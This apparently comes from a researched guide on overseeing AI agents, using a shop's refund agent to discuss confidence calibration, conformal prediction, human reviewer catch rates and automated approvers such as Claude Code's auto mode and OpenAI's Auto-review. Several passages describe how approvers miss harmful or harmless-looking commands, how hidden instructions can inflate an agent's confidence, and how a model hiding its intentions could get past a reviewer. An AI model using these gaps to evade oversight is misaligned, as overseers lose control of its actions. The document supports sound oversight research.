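A constant bias shifts the effective threshold. As in the earlier example, an agent that is five points overconfident will act at a 90% threshold when its true accuracy is only 85%. If the shop knows about the bias, it can raise the threshold to 95% to correct for it. It can't correct a 99% threshold this way, because the new threshold would be 104% and confidence cannot go above 100%. The agent would report 100% for every claim with a true accuracy of at least 95%, so the shop could not tell a 95%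 claim from a 99.9% one.

Real biases also vary from one kind of case to another. In the escalation experiment, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 27 points too high in one condition with Wikipedia comments and 38 points too low in one with loans.

Suppose the refund agent had the same biases on damage claims and late returns, and acted without asking a person only when its confidence was at least 90%. It would pay damage claims when its true accuracy was only 63%. It would always ask about late returns, because it would report 62% confidence even when its decision was certain to be right. Subtracting the average bias of two points would barely change either result, so the shop would have to check and correct the agent's confidence separately for each type of request.

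### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures a related ability in the newest models, which is declining to answer when they don't know a fact. Its 3,000-question test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

The rates differ widely between models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. It was 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting.

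The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model, and its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, although it was right about 87% of the time when it gave a full answer. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate, as the small model LFM3-1.7B did at 8%.

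Guessing has become less common in at least one line of models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the company introduced version 1.1 of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that guessing has increased.

This test measures recall, but a refund agent can look up most of the facts it needs. The rates can help a shop compare how readily models decline to answer when they lack the facts, but they don't show whether refund decisions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

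### From one step to a whole task

If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 61% (0.99^50). To reach 90% for the whole task, each step would need about 99.8%. Slight overconfidence at each step also compounds. If the agent states 99% for each step but is right only 97% of the time, the task's true chance of success is about 22%, while the chance calculated from the agent's stated confidence is 61%.

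Steps in a real task are rarely independent. Suppose a refund has two steps, choosing the item and calculating the amount, and the agent correctly gives each a 50% chance of success. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed when the agent has read the order correctly and both fail when it hasn't, the true chance is 50%. If one step succeeds only when the other fails, the true chance is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* uses a similar example to prove that perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task.

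The same paper measured this effect on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts of up to 50 steps each, and a step counted as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the 50 steps predicted a 13.9% chance of completing them all without an error. The actual figure was 27.4%, because errors tended to occur in the same attempts.

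Multiplying accurate rates was therefore too pessimistic here, but multiplying stated confidence can be far too optimistic. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, the average calibration error was 16–20 points on single questions and 36–53 points on whole chains. The researchers found a relation between errors in only one of four conditions, a weak one that may be due to chance. Even in that condition, overconfidence on single questions accounted for about ten times as much of the overestimate as the relation did.

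*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers three other ways to combine the steps' confidence: using the last step's, the average or the lowest. If nine steps have 99% confidence and one has 60%, the average is 95% and the lowest is 60%. With a 90% threshold, the average would let the refund through. The lowest seems better before a write-back, since one wrong step can ruin the task, but it still overstates the chance of success when many steps each carry a small risk.

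An agent may recover from a wrong step too late to complete its task. In the ALFWorld attempts that contained an error, Qwen3.5-9B made its first mistake about a third of the way through, and its average stated confidence in that step was 86%. It got back to where it had been before the error in about 60% of these attempts but completed the task in only 10% of them, because it had used too many steps.

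### Forecasts for whole tasks

Kaddour and colleagues tested three of the strongest models at the time on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each model, one copy wrote a fix, and another examined it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
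| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking scores are probably a bigger problem for a threshold than the overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly all of its fixes a confidence close to 100%, whether they worked or not. All three models had slightly higher ranking scores when they made the forecast before a fix existed, perhaps because a plausible fix raises confidence even when it is wrong. With only 100 tasks, these differences may be due to chance. Forecasts made during the work often fell as it went on, but about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones.

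Overconfidence would look milder on refunds because an agent that is right 98% of the time can't be more than two points overconfident on average. The shop would still need the agent to be less confident in the 20 wrong refunds than in the correct ones, and these ranking scores give little reason to expect that.

A more capable model can be worse calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the older Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions that required searching for information. Gemini answered 72% correctly and Qwen 66%, but Gemini was overconfident at every step, and its calibration error was about 25 points, compared with 12.5 for Qwen.

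Qwen's forecasts missed by more than the 12.5-point average at some steps, and were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Long attempts often fail, and its forecasts did not drop enough to reflect this. All four of the paper's tests of agents showed this overconfidence at late steps, although Gemini's late-step result rests on only 13 forecasts.

In the ALFWorld test, a rule based only on the number of steps had a ranking score of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence. A shop could therefore try sending unusually long refund cases to an employee, whatever the agent's confidence. In the Gemini test, where nearly all attempts were short, the number of steps didn't help and stated confidence did better.

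### Correcting overconfidence

The usual fix for inaccurate confidence is recalibration. If only 70% of past refunds with a stated confidence of 90% were correct, software replaces 90% with 70%. This can make confidence match accuracy on average, but it can't separate correct refunds from incorrect ones with the same stated confidence.

Llama-3.1-8B was an extreme case on the ALFWorld tasks. Its stated confidence had a ranking score of 0.293, meaning it was usually higher on failures than on successes. Recalibration cut the calibration error from 65 points to almost zero by giving nearly every attempt the same forecast. Someone who checked only the calibration error would have missed that the forecasts were still of little use for telling successes from failures.

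Changing the prompt can also help. When Kaddour and colleagues told the examining copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate, the calibration error fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered confidence about equally on good and bad fixes, and ordinary recalibration reduced the error much further, to 1 point. For the other two models, the prompt lowered confidence more on bad fixes than on good ones. Recalibration cannot make that distinction, but the difference may be due to chance.

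Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent's stated confidence directly. The agent attempted each task six times, and every step earned a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* was the stated confidence and *Y* was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average and stating 100% earns 0.70.

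On ALFWorld, the training reduced the calibration error of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 42 points to below 12 without lowering its success rate. Most of the improvement came from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. The trained agent could often predict at the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had trouble distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A refund agent trained this way might report low confidence on damage claims in general, but not lower its confidence when it has misread a particular order.

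The training also changed which source of confidence worked best. In all three of Hathidara's test environments, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence before the training, but worse after it. A shop should therefore compare the sources again whenever it changes its model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past results to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The refund agent could use it as follows.

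1. The shop collects 999 past claims for which it knows the right decision: full refund, partial refund or refusal.
2. For each claim, software subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right decision from 100%. A high result means that the model favoured a wrong decision.
3. The software sorts the 999 results from low to high and takes the 950th as the cutoff.
4. For a new claim, it calculates the same figure for each possible decision and keeps those at or below the cutoff.
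5. If exactly one decision remains, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it asks an employee.

Suppose the cutoff is 80%, so the software keeps any decision with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 85% to a full refund, 10% to a partial one and 5% to refusal, only the full refund remains and the agent pays it. If the probabilities are 55%, 40% and 5%, two decisions remain and the agent asks a person.

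The method guarantees that the set will contain the right decision for at least 95% of new claims on average. The model doesn't need to be calibrated, because the cutoff comes from actual results. A poor model produces larger sets, so staff get more questions. The guarantee requires the old and new claims to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

The 95% applies to all claims, including those that go to employees. The agent might decide 700 of 1,000 claims alone and pass on the other 300. If 50 of the 1,000 sets lack the right decision, all 50 could be among the 700, and the agent would be wrong on about 7% of the claims it decides alone. The errors could also fall mostly on one rare type of claim.

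An extension called conformal risk control limits an average loss instead. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) describes it as a method for losses that have an upper limit and move in one direction as the threshold changes. A shop could use it to keep wrong payments below an average of $1 per claim. With a $200 cap on refunds and 999 past claims, the method adds a safety margin of $0.20, so the shop would choose a threshold at which past losses averaged no more than about $0.80. Without a cap on refunds, the shop could not calculate the margin.

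### When claims change or customers lie

The 95% guarantee no longer holds if new claims differ too much from past ones, as can happen after a change in returns policy or a faulty batch of heaters. Steps within one task are not exchangeable either, because each depends on the steps before it. The shop can avoid this second problem by treating each refund as a single case, but new refunds must still resemble past ones.

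Doku studies how confidence rules fail under such changes. Raising a threshold normally makes the decisions left to the agent more accurate, but Doku proves that this is guaranteed only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. For example, if refund decisions at 90–95% confidence are right 97% of the time and those above 95% are right only 93% of the time, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% lowers the agent's accuracy to 93%.

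In tests on film recommendations, a confidence measure that counted past ratings worked well when the main problem was missing data. When the test covered a later period, accuracy fell at three points as the threshold was raised, which was no better than dropping cases at random. With measures based on recent data or on disagreement between several models, accuracy fell at only one or two points. Doku argues that adjusting the threshold can't fix a measure that tracks the wrong kind of uncertainty. For example, an agent could be highly confident about a refund because it resembles thousands of past ones, even if the refund policy changed the day before.

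Some versions of conformal prediction update the cutoff as new results arrive, which can often restore the guarantee when conditions drift. But a shop may not learn that a refund was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

Deliberate deception is harder to correct for, because the fraudster chooses the claims. Suppose the sets contain the right decision for 950 of 1,000 ordinary claims. A fraudster then submits 200 more, each with a forged photograph that leaves "full refund" as the only option. The share of sets containing the right decision falls from 95% to 79%, and the agent pays all 200 forged claims without asking. A hidden instruction in a customer's message could also make the agent report 100% confidence. The shop can add the forged claims to its past cases and recalculate the cutoff, but the fraudster can then try a different photograph.

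## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Human approval stops a mistake only if the reviewer notices it. In recent experiments with AI agents, reviewers caught between about one in seven and about three in four unsafe actions. The lowest rate came when a single dangerous command appeared in a long coding session, and the highest when half of the requests were unsafe and the screen explained the effect of each one.

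### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated approver the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the trial behind the decision. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

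The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated approver blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated approver allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated approver also caught nearly all of the commands that testers caught. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated approver stopped by itself.

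Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An employee who approves 1,000 refunds a day passes the fiftieth within the first hour. If the same rates applied to refunds, the employee would catch about one of the 20 wrong ones. This is only a rough comparison. A wrong refund is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, but an employee who handles refunds every day knows what a normal one looks like.

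The sample is large, so the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The design of the trial is a bigger concern. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a database would not have harmed them, and a developer who could lose a week's work might well read more carefully. Anthropic calls them professional testers but refers to them as developers in a chart caption, so it is unclear how many of them would have understood the command. It also doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were just the ones who clicked fastest, the fall from 17% to 5% overstates the effect of fatigue.

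The most important missing figure is how often testers refused safe commands. A reviewer who refuses every command has a catch rate of 100% but is useless, so a catch rate means little without the rate of wrong refusals.

Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. His blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has the same title as the company's. He also pointed out that the automated approver still missed 11% of the commands, and wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting hidden instructions.

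### Approval rates for commands and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. As with refunds, a high approval rate doesn't show whether people review carefully. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and users who catch 13.6% of them approve 97% of all prompts, users who caught every dangerous one would still approve about 96%. The rate does roughly limit how often users wrongly refuse, because people who reject 3% of all prompts can't be rejecting much more than 3% of the safe ones.

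Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas to judge a command they first have to work out its effects. Plans presumably also come up less often than commands, and when the user is already thinking about the task.

A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained errors. The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but much weaker evidence that they catch mistakes in them.

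*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this more directly by having 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Participants who took part in planning and execution could repair imperfect plans and fix errors along the way. However, taking part did not help them judge when to trust the agent, because a plausible plan could mislead them. On some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger model would make fewer bad plans, but the bad ones might be more convincing.

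The refund agent's plan to check the order, apply the returns policy and refund the heater could be faultless, and the agent could still read the wrong order. Approving the plan helps catch misunderstandings about what the shop or the customer wants, but errors in carrying it out need a check just before the payment. Many agents have had neither check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that they typically ran from start to finish and left the user to inspect the final result. By then, a refund would already have gone out.

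### A survey of 203 developers

People who carefully review an agent's work may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they review code and approve actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

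One possible reason is that developers reviewing code can see the changes on the screen and return to them later. A command, however, can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Consistent with this, developers who inspected the changed lines of code one by one were also more careful when approving four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

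Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

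The percentages describe the survey's respondents, not developers in general. The researchers recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the US, and 79% used Claude Code. The answers are also self-reported. Approving a routine action at a glance can be reasonable, and the survey did not measure whether doing so led to harm.

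### Rare errors

Even early in a session, the testers in the Claude Code trial approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The rarity of dangerous commands is probably part of the problem, because people who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

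An experiment with agents fits this pattern. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt stopped 45% of the malicious requests, more than three times the catch rate in the Claude Code trial, where each tester saw one dangerous command in a session. The requests and participants also differed, so rarity may explain only some of the gap.

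As an agent improves and its errors become rarer, the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them. If the refund agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the employee sees a wrong refund once in 500 cases instead of once in 50. Fewer wrong refunds will still go out overall.

### Habituation

People also pay less attention to a message each time they see it. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better.

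In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in real work. Over about seven months, they followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest ones, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study did not measure code quality, and the agents may have improved during those months, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

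Habituation does not make people ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in web browsers. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. One possible reason is that Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a website, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings.

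### Automation bias

A reviewer may also look carefully and then defer to the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without one missed only about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

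Coding agents can give programmers a similar false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. This code passed the available checks, which the researchers had warned covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A shop therefore can't rely on employees to say when they are unsure. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference to how many defects they fixed.

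People's trust in an AI on one task also affects how much they trust it on another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found in an experiment with 240 people that when someone's estimate of an AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next, different task was 3–4 points higher. People then corrected their estimates at about half the ideal rate. An employee who has approved hundreds of correct late returns may start out trusting the agent too much on damage claims and be slow to correct this.

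### Doctors and caseworkers

Experts make the same kinds of mistakes. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a separate set, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

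In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

In benefit decisions, researchers seldom know which recommendations were wrong, so the evidence is less direct. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. Some of the unchanged results were no doubt correct.

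Reviewers did better at a US child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault gave staff some incorrect risk scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Supervision also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of website designs that manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task once the agent did something unexpected. Stopping for that reason also ends some tasks that would have gone well.

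Besides seeing the score, the hotline staff could hear the caller and look up the family's records. The people supervising the web agent could see the page. An employee who sees only the refund agent's summary has nothing to check it against unless they open the order and the customer's photographs, which takes longer than clicking "approve".

### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green's first objection is that, in practice, people mostly cannot notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which the policies expect them to do. His second is that an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks its output, and when harm occurs, that person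 is blamed instead of those who chose the system.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. For a Canadian system at Level III or IV, the department would have to measure how many of the system's errors its officers catch, as well as having an officer make the final decision.

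The experiments with agents support the first objection, at least for reviewers who approve many requests with little information. But the hotline staff show that people can oversee software under some conditions. Green's proposal would still let an agency rely on its reviewers if it had evidence that they catch errors. Few organisations have that evidence now, so the proposal would cause delays.

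Green's argument implies that an organization should never have relied on a weak approval step to make a risky agent acceptable. It is not a reason to remove that step and let the agent act alone.

### Fewer requests

If people tire of approving, asking them less often may help. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found some support for this among US primary-care clinicians, whose software reminds them about tests and treatments. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. However, the study compared visits with more and fewer reminders, and did not test what happens when a clinic removes them.

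In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reduced the number of requests, and people blocked less. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Share of the seven extra actions that went through |
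|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allowed routine actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The participant's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 60% |

Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, so they still had to decide on most of the extra actions. They approved two-thirds of those requests. It is unclear why they were more lenient than participants who reviewed every action. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

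Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do on their five-hundredth refund. Some people may also have welcomed actions they hadn't requested. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

The Claude Code trial gives a better idea of how much an organization could gain by sending reviewers fewer requests. Its testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. If fatigue were the only cause of any later decline, fewer requests would bring a tired reviewer's catch rate back up to about 17%, and the reviewer would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands.

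### Clearer requests

A reviewer can't judge an action without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The study analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and uninformative prompts like this played a part in 31 of them.

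Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Four groups of 20 people saw different versions of each request.

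| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the combined effect as well ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") saved some time and seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but the groups were so small that this extra drop may be due to chance. Stating the effect made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps.

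The third column matters a lot when errors are rare. Suppose an employee reviewed 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong, at the rates in the bottom row. The employee would stop about 15 wrong refunds and refuse about 140 valid ones. With the short description, the employee would stop 9 wrong refunds and refuse about 80 valid ones. Reviewers would probably be less suspicious if only 2% of requests were wrong, so both numbers would be lower in practice. Even so, a refused refund should get a second review before anyone tells the customer no.

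Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) redesigned the record a web agent shows its user so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

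In an earlier test by the same team, a participant ordered a pizza and side dishes through the agent. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. An approval screen for refunds should therefore take the order and the amount from the shop's own database, so that the employee can check the agent's claims against a separate record.

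### Planted test cases

Airports deal with rare targets by adding fake ones. Their scanners can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then show whether the screener found it. A shop could similarly give its reviewers deliberately wrong refunds to check, as long as its software never pays them.

Laboratory work suggests that practice with feedback can help people catch rare targets. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop volunteers from missing such targets, and most failed. A short practice period with many targets and full feedback did work, and the volunteers then stayed alert through a longer stretch with few targets. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, so a team that tries this should also expect more false alarms.

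With coding agents, any such effect may fade quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent sometimes produced code that visibly failed its checks. Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to test planted errors. The effect of feedback may last longer. Programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second half, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had done, though some of that gain could come from practice.

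A second, more certain use of planted cases is to measure a shop's catch rate, which the approval rate can't show. If employees stop 60 of 100 planted refunds, their catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, because an employee who always catches a $9,000 refund for a $40 kettle may still miss a refund for the wrong kettle.

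### Time and authority to refuse

Careful review takes time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect, so more time alone might not have raised the catch rate. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that time and fatigue, among other things, affect how closely they watch an agent. A manager who expects a decision every thirty seconds therefore limits how many orders an employee can open.

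There is less evidence on the effect of reviewers' authority. Giving clerks the power to overrule software does little if they expect trouble for using it, as some of the Polish clerks apparently did. No experiment with agents seems to have varied what happens to reviewers who refuse an agent's action. In a later flight study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held students accountable for their accuracy, and they missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Holding them accountable for speed would presumably have had a different effect.

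Skitka and colleagues tested two other common suggestions, training and a second reviewer, in another simulated flight. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to report. Pairs did no better than individuals. A shop that wants two approvals for large refunds should probably have the second employee open the order and decide before seeing what the first one chose.

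## Can another model approve the actions instead?

Another model can take over most approvals, and it isn't subject to fatigue. In the Claude Code trial, the automated approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6%. But outside researchers found that the same approver often lets an agent exceed limits the user never wrote down. It also has trouble catching commands that look harmless but run harmful code.

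### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer option for developers who had been switching permission checks off (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a health-data configuration, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

1. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder. The user's own rules also apply here, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script.
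2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

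Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. Anthropic blocks sending code or secrets to an outside party in this way, and organisations can add their own rules. A shop, for example, might block changes to a customer's bank details. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps hidden instructions in a web page from reaching it. But the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the refund agent tried to refund order 8841, a classifier like this could not tell whether the agent had found that number in the database or made it up.

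### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives tool results, and it can also run read-only checks. It stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

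*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of auto-review inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user answered three requests instead of 720.

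In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of an overeager agent's harmful actions that the user hadn't authorised. But OpenAI's own testers misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### False blocks and misses

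In March 2026, Anthropic published how often the classifier missed dangerous actions and how often it blocked safe ones.

| Test cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent went too far | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

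The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. If the same rates applied to the shop's 1,000 daily refunds, 20 of them wrong, the first stage alone would stop about 19 wrong refunds and block about 83 valid ones. Both stages together would stop about 17 wrong refunds and block about four valid ones. Most shops would prefer using both stages, unless a wrong refund were very expensive.

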